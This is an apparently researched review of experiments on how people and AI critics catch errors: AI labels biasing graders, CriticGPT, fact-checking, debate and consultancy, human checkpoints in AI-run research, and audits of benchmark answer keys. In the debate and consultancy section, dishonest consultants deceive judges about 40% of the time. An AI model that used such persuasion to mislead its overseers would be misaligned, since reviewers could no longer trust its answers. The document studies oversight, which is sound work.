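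On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. That comparison may overstate the AI's benefit, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first-round consensus. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain could come from practice. There was also no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it is unclear how much the blind first round protected the experts from anchoring.

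### The label "AI"

A reviewer's beliefs about who did the work may also matter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with the same suggested mark, 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grader. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8, and others saw one, which made it 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

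| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues found that when a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought it came from AI. The reported 22% increase comes from a model that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

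The label mattered less than the headline result suggests. Even when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from a fair mark, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. The AI label added about 0.3 points to errors in one direction. Anchoring on the suggested 5 may explain much of the remaining distance, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so there is no baseline.

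It's also unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to a belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading. The effect was strongest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, although some differences between groups were uncertain. If this pattern carries over to technical work, enthusiasm for AI would be a poor reason to choose someone as a reviewer.

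An AI label doesn't reliably make people more sceptical in other settings either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages shifted their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and telling people that the messages were AI-written did not reduce the effect. Political persuasion is very different from checking a drug dose, but in both cases a warning about the source doesn't help the reader find what is wrong.

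The opposite approach is to hide the source. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' ratings of AI answers when they knew the source and when they didn't. Five physicians first put 25 real clinical problems to three AI systems and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new problems and rated answers without knowing whether an AI system or a human researcher had produced each one. The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

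This is weak evidence that knowing the source makes no difference. The stages used different cases, and the physicians could ask follow-up questions in the first but received finished answers in the second. The researchers calculated that the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly a quarter to half a point. In the first stage, 99% of the references in the AI answers were judged relevant, compared with 86% in the second. If the first-stage answers were better, equal ratings could hide some bias against answers that the physicians knew came from AI.

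Blinding also works only if raters can't guess the source, and Krichevsky and colleagues' three physicians recognised ChatGPT's text almost every time. Ben Shitrit and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving all the blinded answers a similar layout, length and style. Even so, hiding the source doesn't make a rating a measure of accuracy. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

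## Experiments that add a panel, an adjudicator or an AI critic

A single reviewer can miss many errors, and the obvious remedy is to add another layer of review. A few experiments compare verdicts with and without that extra layer. The clearest comparison of panels comes from ophthalmology, though the graders judged photographs rather than AI output.

### Eye specialists who discuss their disagreements

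Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-level scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three agreed on a grade, and the agreed grades became the reference answers. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same photographs.

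The table shows how well each arrangement found moderate or worse disease, which 210 of the photographs showed according to the consensus.

| Graders | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 0.9–2.5% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 1.9% |
| One retina specialist | 74–82% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| Majority of all six | 84.8% | 0.5% |

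Voting helped the ophthalmologists almost as much as it would have if their misses had been independent. In that case, a majority of three would have caught 85% of cases. The reason may be that many of the misses were oversights, which the next grader might not repeat. Where the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, the most common cause (36% of 193 photographs) was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. But pooling all six graders gave a lower catch rate than the three specialists had alone.

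Discussion changed 113 of the specialists' majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. It revealed 25 cases of moderate or worse disease that the majority had graded too low, including 22 graded as healthy. A specialist who sees a lesion that two others overlooked would lose a vote, but can point it out to them in a discussion.

Besides these oversights, the ophthalmologists had mistaken dust spots and lens marks for disease and had confused microaneurysms with small haemorrhages, a distinction that can decide whether a case is mild or moderate. During the discussions, the specialists agreed on sharper boundaries between the grades. They also discovered that some of them had used a wider zone than others when checking for swelling near the centre of the retina. Unlike a vote, discussion can therefore clarify an unclear criterion, such as the one that divided the Thai bar examiners.

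How much the discussion improved accuracy is uncertain, because the specialists' final grades were also the reference answer. If all three gave the same wrong grade, it counted as correct, which is the flaw in discrepant resolution that the FDA warns about. The ophthalmologists' figures are more trustworthy because a separate group set the reference answer for them.

### AI critics for code reviewers

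A model can also give the second opinion. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to point out bugs.

McAleese and colleagues needed code with known errors, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The programmers described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other programmers from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took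 about 50 minutes per example. Raters who didn't know who had written each review judged whether it mentioned the planted bug and whether it raised false problems.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. McAleese and colleagues also tested programmers working with CriticGPT, using natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. They gave the programmers a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The resulting reviews were more complete than those by programmers alone, but not more complete than those by CriticGPT alone. Programmers alone raised the fewest false problems, CriticGPT alone raised the most, and programmers working with CriticGPT came in between.

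The programmers mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own. Raters preferred the pair's reviews to an unassisted programmer's 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to an unassisted programmer's 62.8% of the time. The natural bugs are also weak evidence about the errors that people miss, because a person had already found each one.

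McAleese and colleagues also looked at ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. A second rater working alone found a serious problem in 6% of them. Among answers that CriticGPT had flagged, a second rater who could read its critique found one in 24%. Because the second group contained only flagged answers, the higher rate doesn't show that raters caught four times as many bad answers. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, raters would find the same number of bad ones with or without it, but with it they would have to read only a quarter as many answers.

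In the most direct test of verdicts, programmers had 20 minutes to choose the working solution from a pair of answers to a hard competition problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy, because the critic could not find the bugs in these solutions either.

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at OpenAI, which can search a whole code base and run programs. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests many of the comments were useful, but there was no comparison group without the reviewer, so someone might have found some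 of the bugs anyway.

### Fact-checkers with AI help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a larger set of comparisons on factual claims in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked crowdworkers whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Judgments from high-quality human raters served as the reference. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the crowdworkers' majority vote replaced the AI's verdict.

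| Source of the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers (5.5 per sentence on average) | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers deciding the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The crowdworkers were worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 uncertain sentences, where their majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Consulting a weaker reviewer can therefore improve on a stronger one's results if something indicates when to do so. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

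They also varied what the crowdworkers saw of the AI's work. Search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on uncertain sentences the AI had judged correctly. This material did no detectable harm on sentences the AI had judged wrongly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This fits the earlier evidence on anchoring and suggests that a critic should give reviewers material to check and leave the conclusion to them.

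In a later round, with raters who had more practice, evidence no longer helped significantly. Unassisted individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the full AI output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. When these practised raters decided the uncertain sentences without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. Many of the raters who contributed to the 91.3% figure could also have practised in earlier rounds, so some of the apparent gain from evidence in the table may come from experience.

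A follow-up on a wider range of tasks had less encouraging results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans for household robots. Committees of three decided by vote. Some raters worked alone, others chose from up to three candidate answers that Anthropic's Sonnet had written, and a third group worked through each question in smaller parts, many of which Google's Gemini had already filled in.

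| Committee's accuracy | No help | Candidate answers | Smaller parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that the model got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They approved more of the safe plans, but also more of the unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies without clear random assignment, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of these results.

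People and models made different enough errors that combining their answers could in principle have worked. Human errors correlated at about 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between the two models, so a person was potentially a more useful second reviewer for an AI than another AI. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the unassisted committee or Sonnet had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 configurations, even the best selection rule for each one averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Jain and colleagues had one task and a confidence score that tracked accuracy well. Without such a score, people don't know which of the AI's answers need human review.

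In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the unassisted condition had 7.26 ratings per question while the assisted conditions had about 3.15, because it included older ratings by mistake. Larger panels vote more accurately, so AI help appeared to reduce accuracy until they removed the extra ratings. Any comparison of panels with and without help needs panels of equal size.

### Debate and consultancy

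In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In a consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge questions them. Researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using questions about short stories that the judges had not read. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With AI experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute the AI result partly to the models of the time being bad at arguing for a wrong answer. Accuracy also varied by judge, and the two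 best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates.

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have wrongly rejected about 12% of honest advice. How useful such a judge would be depends on how often the consultant is right. If an AI consultant were right 90% of the time and these rates held, the judge would be right 85% of the time (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.6). Accepting every answer would be right 90% of the time but would catch none of the errors, while the judge would catch 60% of them. A debate judge who is right 84% of the time would also be less accurate than accepting every answer from this consultant.

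Khan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models as the experts. The title of their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, states its main result, which McAleese and colleagues summarise as a positive correlation between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this line of work, which includes human and AI judges, as showing that judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate. Current models argue far better than those of 2023, so AI debate and AI consultancy may no longer perform equally well.

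A more basic objection to the hidden-story design is that it makes the judge a non-specialist by withholding information, which a debater can supply by quoting the right passage. A general practitioner who reads the meropenem answer from the first section already has the whole text but lacks expertise, which no quotation can supply. McAleese and colleagues call the story task a "toy setting", though they say it was invaluable for early research. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids hidden text by having the judge check a visible answer, but its main aim is to produce training rewards rather than to help human reviewers.

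Jain and colleagues tested something closer to real review by including a debate among their fact-checking conditions. Crowdworkers, who could search the web themselves, saw one AI analysis arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. These crowdworkers were no more accurate than people without help, and significantly less accurate than those who saw only the evidence. The debate didn't help when the AI's usual verdict was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it. Because the debate had only one round, twice as much text as any other condition, and a model that wasn't trained to argue both sides, the result is stronger evidence against this version of debate than against debate in general.

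### Human checkpoints in AI-run research

A second layer of review can also stop work before it is finished. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one version, the model did everything. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Three experts judged all the results without being told which version had produced each study.

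In the 200 runs of the main experiment, 72% of the fully automated runs failed, compared with 16% of the others. This can't all be due to the checkpoints, because the fixed code changed as well. A further 80 runs separated the two:

| Failed runs, of 20 | Checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 | 7 |
| Code written by the model | 9 | 14 |

With both rows combined, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The checkpoints probably helped, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

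The definition of failure also favours them. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when a person stopped a flawed study, because the study never reached readers. In one case, the model had compared rural and urban residents to estimate how health insurance affects inflammation. A statistical check showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the insurance began. Early drafts understated this, and the person at the last checkpoint refused publication.

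Stopping a flawed run is a success for a reviewer, but it doesn't produce a usable study. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with checkpoints lacked a credible method, but only 16 runs counted as failures. Someone had presumably stopped the others, which number at least 19. The share of runs with a credible method, which rose from 31% to 65%, is a better measure than the failure rate of how much good research the system produced.

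Someone who stopped every study would score perfectly under the same rule. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many runs people stopped, or whether any of the stopped runs were sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The blinding also can't have been complete, because a record that ends with a person's refusal could only come from the version with checkpoints.

### Gains, false alarms and cost

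These experiments used different tasks and measures, so readers can't use the table to rank the designs. It does show how rarely researchers measured false alarms and cost alongside the gain from the added review.

| Added layer | Gain | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three ophthalmologists instead of one | Catch rate up from about 76% to 84% | Almost unchanged | Three times the reading |
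| Discussion among three specialists | 25 more cases than their vote found | 10 fewer, by the panel's own standard | Extra time on every disagreement |
| AI critic for a programmer | More complete reviews | More than without the critic | A model run, plus time to check its comments |
| Crowdworkers for uncertain AI verdicts | Accuracy up from 87.7% to 89.3% | Not reported separately | About 1,540 ratings |
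| Human checkpoints | Failures down from 21 to 13, of 40 | Unknown | People's time not measured |

In the fact-checking experiment, the crowdworkers' 1,540 or so ratings made about 30 more verdicts correct. They completed 13 to 25 ratings an hour, depending on the round, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two to four hours of work. That is a lot for one sentence in a chatbot's answer, but it might be worthwhile for a drug dose. Discussion also takes a lot of work, and Krause and colleagues limited it to 0.22% of the images they used to develop a grading algorithm.

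For an AI critic, most of the cost is in the comments that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes make rating mistakes after reading about a problem that doesn't exist. Trębacz and colleagues weigh this against the benefit by estimating the value of each comment as

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour to fix later, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Comments are then worth showing if more than about 21% of them are right. If the bug would cost ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%, and a critic that is usually wrong would still be worth having, provided that reviewers kept checking its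 comments.

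## Audits of answers that experts had already approved

A second review can also come after experts have approved an answer and other people have begun to rely on it. Researchers have carried out several such audits of the reference answers in benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a mark.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

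Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 hard questions in subjects from mathematics and medicine to classics. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it, and they describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

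Each question first had to stump several leading AI models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and its author could revise it in response. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the reviewers' instructions. Each review was estimated to take three to five minutes. Reviewers were supposed to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Their scores, from 0 to 5, mainly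 reflected difficulty, originality and precision. A reviewer who doubted an answer could choose "unsure", but no score meant that the answer had been confirmed as correct.

The organisers chose the most thorough first-round reviewers for the second round. These reviewers graded the questions again using the earlier feedback, and the organisers made the final selection. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors, because they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full. Expert approval therefore meant that a question looked hard, clear and plausible, not that someone had worked out the answer and reached the same result.

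### Why the audits of HLE disagree

FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, published an audit of HLE in July 2025. The audit covered 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). An AI agent searched the literature for evidence about each answer, and independent specialists took part in the review. About 29% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research, around half were supported, and roughly 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

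In one of FutureHouse's examples, the question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, it may not be a gas, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The organisers ran audits of their own, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole benchmark.

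| Audit | Questions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | AI literature search and specialists | 29% conflict with published research |
| Organisers, all subjects | Sample of 200 | Students solved each question in full, and authors could reply | 15.4% in dispute |
| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Several reviewers, and authors could reply | 18% in dispute, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
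| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts and AI models, followed by repairs | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. When the organisers counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, their rate rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Some of the extra objections are probably false alarms, as happens when either of two reviewers can reject an output. But in several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper needed to confirm the answer.

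The organisers' procedure could err in the other direction. Contributors helped settle disputes about their own questions, and some may have been reluctant to give up a question that had earned them a prize or authorship of the paper. An answer that conflicts with the literature may also still be correct, because some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which published work may not cover.

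The 15.4% figure comes from an audit done after the organisers had partly cleaned the benchmark. They used a first audit of 200 questions to find common faults, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then audited another 200. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the rate for all subjects may not be lower than the 18% for biology, chemistry and health.

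Zhai and colleagues applied a much stricter test. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models tried the question eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether it passed. To pass, a question needed positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were right, even if no one had found a fault in it. The researchers reasoned that a faulty question distorts scores, while leaving out a sound one only makes the benchmark smaller.

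The auditors judged the answers valid for about half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass at this stage. In mathematics, 59.6% of the answers were valid and 36.8% were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% were valid, but most of the rest were uncertain rather than wrong. The researchers attempted repairs only in five fields where experts can settle an answer fairly objectively, so a history question could be classed as uncertain because of its subject.

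Many of the 1,143 revised questions also had a correct answer, because some revisions only improved the explanation. Model scores can be used to estimate roughly how many revisions changed a question's wording or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions changed in this way and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models. If that share holds for the whole benchmark, about 650 questions would have changed, including some where only the wording was wrong. This estimate excludes any errors among the uncertain questions.

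Some of the corrections are also debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the share of the draft that the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because of small numerical differences between calculations on graphics chips. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer for real hardware.

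### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

Ríos traces HLE's errors to the rule that a question was accepted only if AI models failed it. A model could fail because the question was too hard or because the reference answer was wrong and the model's was right, and the filter accepted the question in either case.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never match a wrong reference answer. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that models solve and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. Of the 240 questions left, 21% have wrong reference answers, up from 5% before the filter. A model that answered all 240 correctly would score only 79%.

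If $w$ is the share of wrong answers before filtering and $s$ is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-s)}$$

If models solve 95% of the sound questions, the share of wrong answers among the questions kept rises to 51%. As models improve, a benchmark that keeps only the questions they fail therefore needs better human review to stay equally accurate. In the first example, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 wrong answers, without rejecting any sound question, to bring the share back to 5%. That 80% catch rate is higher than most individual reviewers achieved in the experiments described earlier, and HLE's reviewers did not have to solve the questions.

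The assumption that models never match a wrong answer exaggerates the effect. If a question's writer shares a common misconception with the models, the models will "solve" the question and the filter will remove it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect in practice using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Two groups had rechecked the labels by hand, and the main check found that 11.1% were wrong. Among the photographs that one standard model misclassified, 28% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 that all 66 models misclassified, 61% did.

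Guo's figures imply that about four-fifths of the photographs with wrong labels dropped out because at least one of the 66 models matched the label. But fewer than 2% of the photographs with correct labels remained, so wrong labels still became the majority.

Human selection after the filter may undo the damage. For ImageNet-A, another set of photographs that a model had failed, people picked out clear images of single objects. Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample from this set, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The filter itself may be part of the reason, because it let models choose among only 200 of the 1,000 labels. Guo found that such a restriction lets fewer photographs through without raising the share of wrong labels among them. Human selection may also be less practical in organic chemistry, where verifying an answer takes much longer than checking what a photograph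 shows.

HLE shows signs of the same effect. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the faulty wording and answers, all seven models in their main comparison scored higher on the corrected questions than on the full exam. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on the corrected questions and 43.3% overall. Many of these questions had apparently passed the filter because the answer key was wrong, not because they were especially hard. However, AI models helped suggest the corrections, which could have favoured the kinds of answer that models give.

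Auditors can use the selection effect to decide which questions to check. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers checked by hand every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 such questions, and none in the keys to an introductory college exam or a doctoral exam. In older benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, faulty questions can account for most of the remaining failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that in four of them, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the leading models' reported error rate.

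### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In a coding benchmark, the tests serve as the reference answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to add a feature to existing software, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and difficult cases received further review.

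| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The full code base, which the agents could search and run | The task description, tests and reference solution, then the filter's analysis |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Tasks with tests that let incomplete work pass | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

The agents could see whether the surrounding code made up for a vague description. For example, a request that seems to omit a naming rule may be clear to anyone who looks at the names used in neighbouring files. This may be why the agents and researcher cleared more tasks. The engineers noticed more than twice as many tasks with inadequate tests and more often found several faults in the same task. When the first review assigned a fault to a category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74% of the time.

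Neither count is clearly right, and OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. The engineers' most common verdict was not "not broken" for any flagged task, so the 37 they did not count as broken probably had milder faults. The engineers read the filter's analysis only after forming their own view, which should have limited anchoring, but they knew that every task they reviewed was suspect. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

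It would also have shown what the filter missed. The 445 unflagged tasks received neither review, so any faults among them remain, just as shared errors remain when an adjudicator sees only disagreements. If one in ten of those tasks were broken, the total by the engineers' standard would be 40% instead of 34%. Inadequate tests are the likeliest gap, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. (Software maintainers also reject some code that has passed its tests.)

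Models can pass some "broken" tasks. The leading models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, which means about 144 failures. Even if all of these were on broken tasks, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review judged broken. It could have done so by guessing an unstated requirement, benefiting from inadequate tests or having seen the solution in training. The faults could therefore raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that developers use the benchmark.

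### Physicians recalculate the answers in MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and a script used them to calculate the reference answer. People apparently checked the results, since *MEDIC* (2024) describes the test set as manually verified.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-examined the 1,047 test cases in three steps:

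1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each reference answer and how the benchmark had arrived at it. It did this five times per case, and in 279 cases (26.6%) at least four of the five runs found a likely error.
2. The same model calculated each score from the notes alone, without seeing the original answer. Its five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer in 887 cases. In 220 of those, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the notes did not support any answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
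3. Three physicians on the research team calculated the scores for 50 of the cases where the original and new answers differed most. One physician handled each case, in most instances without seeing either answer.

The physicians' results matched the new answers in 37 of the 50 cases (74%) and the original ones in 10 (20%). The researchers had picked the most disputed cases, so the 80% that didn't match the original answers can't be applied to the whole test set. If 80% of all 286 suspect cases were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would be about 22%. That could be too high, since smaller discrepancies may not reflect errors in the original answers. It could also be too low, since it assumes no errors among the other 761 cases, including 160 in which Gemini's runs did not agree well enough to produce an answer.

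The similar rates in the first two steps add little confidence, because the same model carried out both and could have misread the same scoring rule each time. The physicians are the only independent check, but each case had only one physician, whose mistakes would count as correct answers. Judged against the physicians' answers, the new answers were still wrong in about a quarter of the hardest cases.

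The errors came from several stages. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the script counted one part of a coma score twice. In a third, the question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's was low. A reviewer who only repeated the arithmetic would have missed the first and third errors.

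*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited the benchmark for a different kind of fault, errors in the calculators' code, and fixed more than 20. One error was in the factor for converting a fentanyl patch into an equivalent dose of morphine, which was 0.13 instead of 2.4 and made the result about 18 times too small. An error like that can affect every case that uses the calculator, so reading the code once may be more efficient than checking the cases one by one. Because of these audits, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) used a corrected release of the benchmark.

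The original errors affected both testing and training. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. After training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%, a gain more than twice as large.

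### Why later reviewers found more

None of these audits changed one condition at a time, so we can't say how much each advantage contributed. Time was probably important for HLE, where the first reviewers spent a few minutes on each question and the later auditors solved questions in full. The organisers could perhaps have found the time for this from the start. One to three reviews of 13,000 questions, at three to five minutes each, take between 650 and 3,250 hours. Spending an hour on each of the 2,500 questions in the final set would take 2,500 hours. A quick first look followed by a careful check of the questions that passed would also focus the effort on the set where the filter has concentrated the errors.

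More time alone would not always have been enough. FutureHouse's agent searched the scientific literature, Gemini looked up scoring rules and ran calculations, and OpenAI's agents ran the software. A physician working from memory could spend an hour on a note and still apply an outdated version of a score.

It also matters whether reviewers see the original answer before working out their own. HLE's first reviewers saw the author's answer and explanation along with the question, so a plausible explanation could sway them. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, physicians did most of their calculations from the notes alone. A physician who works this way can still make the same mistake as the original author, but not because the author's explanation was persuasive. Working out the answer independently suits questions with a definite result, but works less well for code, where many different solutions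 can be right.

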